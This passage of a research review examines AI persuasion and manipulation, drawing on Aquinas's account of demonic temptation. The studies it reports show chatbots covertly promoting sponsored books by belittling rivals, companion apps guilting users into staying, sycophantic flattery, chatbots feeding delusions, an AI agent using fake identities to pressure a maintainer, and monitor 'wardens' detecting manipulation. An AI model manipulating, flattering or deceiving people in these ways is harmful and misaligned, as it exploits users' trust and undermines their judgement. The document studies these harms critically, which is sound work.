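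Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing. If the last reason is right, making many claims can partly make up for not knowing the person. An AI that knows nothing about a judge can make 37 suggestions, where a demon that knew him well would need only one to tempt him. Cassian's thieves, who scatter sand in the dark, also use quantity to make up for what they don't know.

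### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It pooled 12 comparisons between language models and people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness. The pooled effect was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.09.

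Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the studies they included used older models, from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. The human competitors also had far less training than world champion debaters. These weaker opponents should have made it easier for AI to win, which would offset some of the disadvantage of using older models.

The format of the studies probably explains more. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single finished text. Human writers can take as long as they like over such a text, so an AI's speed gives it no advantage. The slowed AI in the 2026 experiment had also lost most of its advantage in speed and length, and it too was about as persuasive as people. If this explanation is right, the two results are consistent, and AI and people persuade about equally well when they say about as much.

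Examples in the table that Bengio and colleagues compiled fit this pattern. In a study of static messages on policy issues, AI moved opinion by 9 points and people by 8. In another, AI-written propaganda had an effect of 21.2 points and real propaganda 23. But in a study of conversations about trivia questions, AI changed beliefs by 17 points and people by 9.

The meta-analysis gives only weak support to this explanation. When Hölbling and colleagues compared conversations with single texts directly, they found no significant difference. They did find one when they also accounted for the model and the subject, but that analysis estimated the influence of five factors from 12 results and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which suggests that it was fitting noise. Results also varied across studies much more than chance would explain, so an average of zero does not mean that AI and people are equally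 persuasive in every setting.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Researchers can measure how much knowing the target helps only by varying that knowledge separately from everything else. The largest study to do this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person, and measured how far each change moved opinions.

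| What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 with GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Open-source models with and without a reward model | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Models trained with ten times as much computing | 1.59 |
| Companies' own models with and without a reward model | 0.63 |
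| Models with and without information about the person | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were roughly the same size, so the difference between them presumably comes from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a mass of text. OpenAI has not said what it changed. The researchers also did their own post-training, using earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicts which reply would be most persuasive. They then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations produced no reliable gain.

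Larger models were more persuasive overall, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. Of the instructions tested, telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than models given only the plain instruction.

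The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways. The simplest was to add the person's starting opinion and reasons for it to the model's instructions. The other two used these details and nine more facts, such as age, education and party, either to train the model or to help the reward model choose replies. None of these methods added more than a point. The average gain, 0.43 points, is probably not zero, since its margin of error runs from 0.22 to 0.64. But a typical conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so knowing these facts made the AI only about a twentieth more persuasive.

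The experiment measured what a profile adds to a conversation already under way, so its result is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that AI persuades as Cassian's demons do. Even without a profile, the model read what the person wrote over an average of seven turns and could answer their particular doubts. Conversations moved people between 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that gain may come from saying more and some from learning about the person along the way, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not separate the two.

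The profiles were also thin, with nothing about the person's habits or debts. Richer profiles might not have helped these models much, because digital twins predict people's answers to new questions poorly. A small gain from personalisation could therefore mean that knowing a person matters little for persuading him, or that the models had too little knowledge of him to make a difference.

### Evidence that personalisation helps

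Some studies report larger gains. In the best known, by Salvi and colleagues (2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some of the persuaders had demographic information about their opponents. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study had 900 participants, and that GPT-4 with personal information had a success rate of 64.4% and 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human debater without it.

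The two figures, 81.2% and 64.4%, appear to express the same result. If two persuaders are equally good, the odds that one does better than the other are 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 64.4% (1.812 ÷ 2.812). The 64.4% is therefore a comparison between persuaders, not the share of opponents GPT-4 converted.

The comparison also sets an AI with information against a person without it, so it changes two things at once. Measuring how much the information contributed requires testing GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues ran that version, and Hölbling and colleagues list it as a separate comparison with 300 participants. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a large advantage from personalisation, but not one as small as 0.43 points.

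Dalmiere and colleagues then ran their own experiment on ten topics that had produced the most changes of mind in Salvi's debates. In it, 835 Americans read either neutral texts or persuasive ones that a model had tailored to their profiles. GPT-4's personalised texts moved readers no more than the neutral texts did. A small model did better after training on persuasive arguments. A profile is evidently not enough to make a text persuasive, but because every persuasive text was personalised, the experiment cannot show whether the profiles helped a little, had no effect or made the texts less persuasive.

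*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared charity appeals written to match the reader, generic appeals, and appeals written for a different sort of person. The matched appeals raised more than the generic ones in the second study but not in the first, while the mismatched appeals did worse than both in each study. A wrong guess about the reader may therefore reduce donations more reliably than a right guess increases them. This is a serious problem for automated profiling, which often guesses wrong about individuals. A demon that misread why a monk was impatient would likewise have tempted him with the wrong thing.

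Researchers also mean different things by personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) uses an older classification with three kinds. A message can signal that somebody wrote it for the reader, as when an email greets a lonely widower by name and mentions his football team. It can give him information about himself. Or it can address whatever determines his behaviour, as Aquinas's tempter does when it looks for the vice to which a man is most prone. Most studies ask a model to adapt to someone's opinions or demographic group, which may or may not address what determines his behaviour.

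The studies also measure success differently, which matters because people can like a persuader better, or find its message more convincing, without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates how persuasive people find an AI from how far their attitudes move, because in earlier experiments emotional language changed people's trust in a chatbot without consistently changing what they donated. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred models trained on their own preferences.

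Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to test personalisation outside the laboratory by having AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit forum where members post their opinions and invite others to change them. Some of the AI comments used personal details that a model had inferred from a member's earlier posts. The researchers did not tell the members, and when the experiment came to light in 2025, the forum's moderators and many members objected strongly. The team then decided not to publish it. The experiment was more realistic than a paid survey in that people were discussing subjects they had chosen. But they had also asked for counterarguments, so they were unusually willing targets, and an unpublished experiment is weak evidence either way.

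Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on personalisation mixed, with gains of about 3 points in some studies and little or no gain in others. The largest experiment supports the lower estimates. The contest with the debaters and canvassers is the strongest test with newer models, but it cannot show whether personalisation helps, because it varied how fast and how much the AI wrote, not what it knew about its target.

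### Facts and the persuading clerk

In Aquinas's terms, AI in these experiments seems to work more by persuading people that something is good than through images and passions. It resembles the clerk who tells the judge that everyone accepts gifts, but it can quickly cite many precedents.

The clerk can persuade the judge this way without telling the truth. If he falsely says that the law allows gifts after a verdict, the judge's will still follows his reason, but his reason starts from a false premise. Passion works differently, because a greedy judge knows the rule and fails to apply it. A false claim is closer to one of the demon's false wonders. The judge's reason remains free, but that does not protect him if he cannot check what he hears.

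In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, automated fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older GPT-4o. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

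The false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. In one test, a model told to use invented information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs short of accurate ones and adds false ones.

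People in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So people persuaded by false claims had used their judgement but were still misled. This is manipulation in the sense of influence that works by deceiving someone, even if the model did not intend to deceive.

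Selective truth is harder to classify, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives it as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Suppose everything the clerk says is true, but he leaves out the two judges who went to prison. If the litigant has openly hired him to argue for the gift, the judge knows to expect one side of the case and can ask for the other. If the clerk poses as a neutral adviser, he deceives the judge with the same facts. Persuasion can therefore be manipulative even when every claim is accurate, and counting errors will not detect it.

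Many claims at once might also weaken judgement without any passion, by using up attention as strong desire does in Aquinas's account. A judge who has to take in 300 words at a time may have little attention left for the reason to refuse the gift. Hackenburg and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2026, that long, fast messages gave people less chance to object. They expected opinions formed this way to fade faster, but AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because so little of the human effect remained that the two can't be compared precisely.

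Images and passions may still play a part. People who talked to the AI about Save the Children rated it above the canvassers for stirring their emotions as well as for providing information, although people who feel convinced may give high marks for everything. Most of these experiments asked calm people about government policy, and none included a temptation like silver on a table or a free bet late at night.

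### An experiment on knowledge of the target

A better experiment would use one current model and vary only what it knows. Each participant would be in one of five groups:

1. He reads messages that the model wrote for another participant, so they respond to nothing about him.
2. He has a live conversation with the model, which has no profile.
3. He has a live conversation, and the model has someone else's profile in place of his.
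4. He has a live conversation, and the model has a few facts about him.
5. He has a live conversation, and the model has a long interview with him and, with his consent, months of his messages.

The difference between the first two groups would show what the model learns from the conversation, and the third would show how much a wrong profile weakens its persuasion. A sixth group could let the model follow the person's pulse, which would bring it as close to Aquinas's demon as present equipment allows. *Sensed but Not Told* already studies persuasion that adapts to hidden bodily signals.

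The researchers would also have to limit the model to three claims in some conversations and 30 in others. If making many claims compensates for not knowing the target, a good profile should help a great deal with three claims and very little with 30. If even the long interview doesn't help when the model is limited to three claims, Cassian's assumption that a tempter benefits from studying his target would look doubtful, at least for this kind of persuasion. If only the long interview helps, the small effects found so far would reflect poor profiles, and could grow as profiling improves.

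Such an experiment is feasible if the effect is large. The 2026 study had about 1,000 conversations in each human group and measured differences to within about 1.5 points, which is precise enough to detect an advantage of 3 points. To measure an advantage of 0.43 points to within 0.2, researchers would need more than 50 times as many conversations.

Even this design would not test whether knowing the target helps a persuader choose what to raise and when. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject, the moment and the person, and the persuader decided only what to say. Aquinas's demon uses what it knows mainly to choose the temptation, and a betting company uses a customer's record to decide whom to write to and when. For some participants, the model should therefore be free to choose which of 20 charities to promote and when during the week to do it. A profile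 that adds half a point to the effect of an argument about railways might add far more when the model can also use it to choose the charity and the time.

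## Whether people remain free to resist AI influence

A chatbot, like a demon in Aquinas's account, may sway many people without compelling any of them. Experiments that measure average shifts in opinion cannot show whether the people who changed their minds could have done otherwise. That depends on whether they noticed the influence, what they did once they had, and how sound their judgement was.

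### A chatbot that promotes books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer shoppers. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no more likely than any other to suit a particular reader. One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

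| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

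A reader's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the chat format made little difference by itself. The instruction to persuade made a large difference, yet only 22.3% of readers in that group reported any bias.

The models praised the sponsored books, but their success was more closely linked to how they treated the other books, which they described briefly and flatly or with added warnings. The link is only a correlation, because each model chose its tactics during the conversation. Still, it suggests a way to keep reasons out of someone's mind without arousing any passion. A reader who hears nothing good about a rival novel has little reason to pick it. The researchers had also asked people not to look the books up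 online, which removed an easy way to check what the models said.

Labels and a warning lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so disclosure may have had no effect or may have cut the share by 12 points. A reader who sees a label and still takes the book may like the sound of it, so her choice doesn't necessarily mean she failed to resist. She may also have reported no bias because the promotion was open, which would lower the detection score even though she had seen every label.

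After choosing, people could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because persuaded readers valued their books as much as other readers did. But most people in every group took the dollar, so the conviction was not very strong. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. The rest kept their book even with this information, which is some evidence that they could still judge for themselves.

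### Averages and individuals

In the chatbot group given neutral descriptions, 73.2% of readers chose a book that was not sponsored, compared with 38.8% in the group the chatbot tried to persuade. If persuasion put no one off a sponsored book, this difference of 34.4 percentage points means it changed the choice of roughly 47% of the readers who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

This figure could mean that 47% of these readers could not resist the chatbot and the rest were immune to it, or that each reader had a nearly even chance of going along with it. Each person made only one choice, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even if the same people gave in every time, they might do so because they did not much care which novel they got. The average therefore does not show that the chatbot compelled anyone.

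The refusals also don't show that everyone was equally free. Some readers may have found it easy to refuse because they arrived with a title in mind. In a summer 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. This shows that the maintainer could resist that pressure, but a less experienced person, or one with no colleague to ask, might not have. Fake identities also make refusal harder without affecting anyone's passions, because several strangers who seem to agree look like independent evidence that their request is reasonable.

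### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps such as Replika offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others that the chatbot would suffer, and some described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to support mental health, produced no such replies, so companies can evidently build companions that don't manipulate users into staying.

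The researchers then had 1,161 people talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and send a scripted farewell. People who got a plain goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read that Jessie wanted to say one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Pleading kept people for about 42 seconds. Questionnaires linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to guilt or enjoyment.

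De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. For a minute or so, they were doing something they had said they did not want to do. But they could end the conversation with a button on the screen, and nobody could stay more than ten extra minutes. The researchers had also told people when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. Guilt might matter more after a year with the same companion than after fifteen minutes with Jessie.

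In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made a model warmer or colder by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

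Their attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They felt less and less understood, yet were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though the month had not discernibly improved their psychological or social health.

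Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and a person with an addiction may keep wanting something while liking it less and less. Kirk and colleagues found an early sign of this separation. It is still far from addiction, because the average changes were small and a person can be sad to lose something without being unable to give it up.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but on average the models sided with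 the writer in 51% of them.

In one of the researchers' three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the non-flattering version making people more self-critical. In a separate experiment, the effects were much the same whether people thought an AI or a human had written the reply.

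A flattering chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons well. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this with a guessing game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. The player has to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The real rule is that all three numbers are even, but suppose a player guesses that they must also go up by two. A flattering chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, which fits both her guess and the real rule, so it doesn't reveal her mistake.

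To see why this misleads her, suppose that 10 possible examples fit her guess, and that 100 fit the real rule, including those 10. She assumes that the chatbot picks at random from whatever the rule allows. In that case, 8, 10, 12 has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up if her guess is right and a 1 in 100 chance if the broader rule is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply the odds on her guess by the ratio of these chances:

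new odds = old odds × (1/10 ÷ 1/100) = old odds × 10

After two such examples, she puts the odds on her guess at 100 times what they were. But the chatbot chose the examples to match her guess and would have chosen the same ones under either rule, so they are no evidence that her guess is right.

Batista and Griffiths tried the game on 557 people. Of those who received random examples of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who played with the default GPT-5.1. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to flatter. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a mathematical study from the same month, concludes that restricting a flattering chatbot to facts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. This is presumably because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention.

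People who play the guessing game reason freely from a false belief, like the judge whose clerk misstates the law. They could correct that belief if they learned how the chatbot chooses its examples, so this kind of flattery deceives them without fettering their reason.

### Delusional thinking

Some people have developed delusions, or become more deluded, during weeks of intense chatbot use, so chatbots may be able to damage the ability to judge. The evidence for this comes mostly from individual cases and is much weaker than the experimental evidence on flattery.

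Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used statistics to study how false beliefs spread in conversations that Moore and colleagues describe. An explanation in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the messages better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot.

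These studies describe what happens in such conversations, but not how common the conversations are. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had suffered harm and excluded logs with no sign of delusion. Without comparing them with similar users who stayed well, the researchers cannot say whether the flattery caused the harm.

Psychiatrists are also cautious. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and the existing evidence cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. In some cases, the delusions came before the heavy chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who already believed he was receiving coded messages online when he was referred for treatment, and who later began to spend most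 evenings with a chatbot. In another case, reported in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's flattery and errors, but call this mechanism provisional.

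Plaintiffs in lawsuits make stronger claims. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports the case of Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that ChatGPT endorsed his belief that he was Jesus Christ, even though he had repeatedly told it about his condition. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that brings such cases, announced three more in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These allegations are not findings, since a complaint gives one side's account and selects the messages that support it.

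Lines was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, flattered simulated users much less and challenged them more. The test shows that companies can change how much a chatbot flatters people, but not what caused Lines's illness.

### Children, addiction and psychosis

If a person's judgement is impaired, others bear more of the responsibility for the result. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a round-up of cases against OpenAI, includes the suit over Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. OpenAI denied the allegations and attributed the harm, so far as it had a cause, to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, among other things. Courts will decide such cases under the law on negligence and defective products. Morally, however, blaming misuse is justified only to the extent that the user could have used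 the product properly, and the argument becomes weaker the more signs the company has that the user could not.

Children lack full judgement. Aquinas says in the *Summa* that a child below the age of discretion does not commit mortal sin, because lack of years hinders the use of reason. An adult who gives a child a persuasive chatbot therefore cannot blame the child for failing to resist it. The experiments described above recruited adults, so they give little idea of how a 13-year-old would respond. The question is pressing because 52% of American teenagers in a survey cited by Moore and colleagues said they regularly used AI for companionship.

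Someone with an addiction may fully understand that it is ruining him. A gambler might be responsible for a craving he knowingly fed, by Aquinas's rule for the man who deliberately gets drunk. But a lonely widower who opens a betting app to chat about football does not choose to depend on it. The company that runs the app can see his bets rising each month and may recognise the pattern long before he does. He is partly responsible while he can still stop, but so is the company if it keeps sending him free bets.

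A person with psychosis may argue fluently from beliefs that no evidence can change. If the illness has taken away his ability to judge, he is not to blame for what he does. If he was ill before he used a chatbot, the chatbot did not take that ability away. Its maker may still be responsible for making him worse, just as a barman is responsible if he keeps serving a customer who is too drunk to stand.

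### Warnings during the conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI can help people resist. They had 120 people make four decisions with an AI adviser, such as whom to hire and which investment fund to buy. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden aim, for example to sell a fund with a high fee. Some participants also had a warden, a second model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings when it detected manipulation.

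Adding a warden cut the manipulative advisers' success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adviser. The largest reduction was 45 points, for investments. The 19-point reduction in hiring could have been chance. Some people would presumably have picked the worse option without any manipulation, so manipulation doesn't account for all of the remaining 30.4%. Personality profiles gave the advisers no reliable advantage, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

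The warnings also hindered honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points when a warden was present. In hiring, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

A warden might help people more than a label because it comments on what the adviser is doing while the person is still deciding. If Aquinas is right that people often fail to apply a rule they know, a timely reminder should work better than a general notice. However, the experiments with books and wardens used different tasks, so they cannot show which method is better.

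It is also unclear whether the warden made people freer. They rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, and some may just have obeyed the warden instead of the first AI. A company that ran both AIs could use that trust for its own ends. Researchers could test whether people had become freer by removing the warden after several conversations and seeing if they could recognise manipulation on their own.

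### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, which work below the level of awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if three further conditions are met:

1. The system materially distorts people's behaviour, as its aim or its effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
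2. It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The result causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition requires less than compulsion, because a person whose ability to decide is impaired can still be able to refuse. The ban can also apply to a company that did not aim to distort anyone's behaviour. Lawyers could still argue over whether flattery that emerged from training is "purposefully" manipulative.

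A chatbot that secretly promoted e-books might meet the first two conditions, but buying an unsuitable novel is hardly a significant harm. The EU's older rules against hidden advertising fit that case better. A chatbot that tricked a pensioner into a ruinous investment would be a stronger candidate for the ban.

A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. To be banned, the system must also distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban clearly protects children, and a severe mental illness may count as a disability. Loneliness is harder to fit into these categories.

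A third ban covers AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not require proof of harm. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. An employer may not use a camera to detect whether a clerk is bored, but the ban does not cover a program that judges his mood only from the content of his emails. It also does not cover a betting company that studies a customer's voice, because the customer is neither its employee nor its student. A company that breaks any of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

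Human rights law protects thought more broadly. Article 18 of both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees freedom of thought, as does Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights. States may sometimes restrict how people express or act on their beliefs, but they may not restrict thought itself. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee said that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right also bars others from impermissibly altering a person's thoughts.

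These protections roughly match the two aims of Aquinas's demon, to learn what a person thinks and to change it. But the treaties bind states, so someone complaining about a company will usually have to argue that the state failed to protect them. The right also cannot forbid all influence, because freedom of expression protects ordinary persuasion. Courts have said little about where permissible persuasion ends, so the right is hard to apply to a particular chatbot.

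### Evidence of compulsion

Under English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 says that a person lacks the capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. An unwise decision alone does not prove incapacity. Being unable to "use or weigh" information is close to the condition Aquinas describes, in which a man can recite a rule but cannot apply it.

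An experiment on compulsion would have to follow individuals over many occasions. Suppose a man says in advance that he wants to stop chatting at nine each evening. On different evenings, researchers give him a manipulative chatbot, a neutral one or none, and offer him different sums for stopping on time. If he stops for £5, he is able to stop, even if he usually carries on without the money. Compulsion would be a likely explanation if he wanted to stop and had the exit button in front of him, but failed night after night even when offered £500, and only with the manipulative chatbot.

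The researchers would also need to ask him at five past nine why he had meant to stop. If he could not follow the question, his reason would be fettered in something like Aquinas's sense. If he could explain clearly and still not stop, that would be a problem for Aquinas, who holds that a person whose reason is working can always resist.

No ethics committee should let researchers try to put someone in either state. Researchers could instead study what happens when a company withdraws a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, using medical assessments from before and after. If users' delusions faded soon after the withdrawal, but persisted in similar patients who still had a flattering chatbot, the withdrawn model had probably helped to sustain the delusions. It would still be unclear whether these users could have stopped using it earlier, while their judgement was sound.
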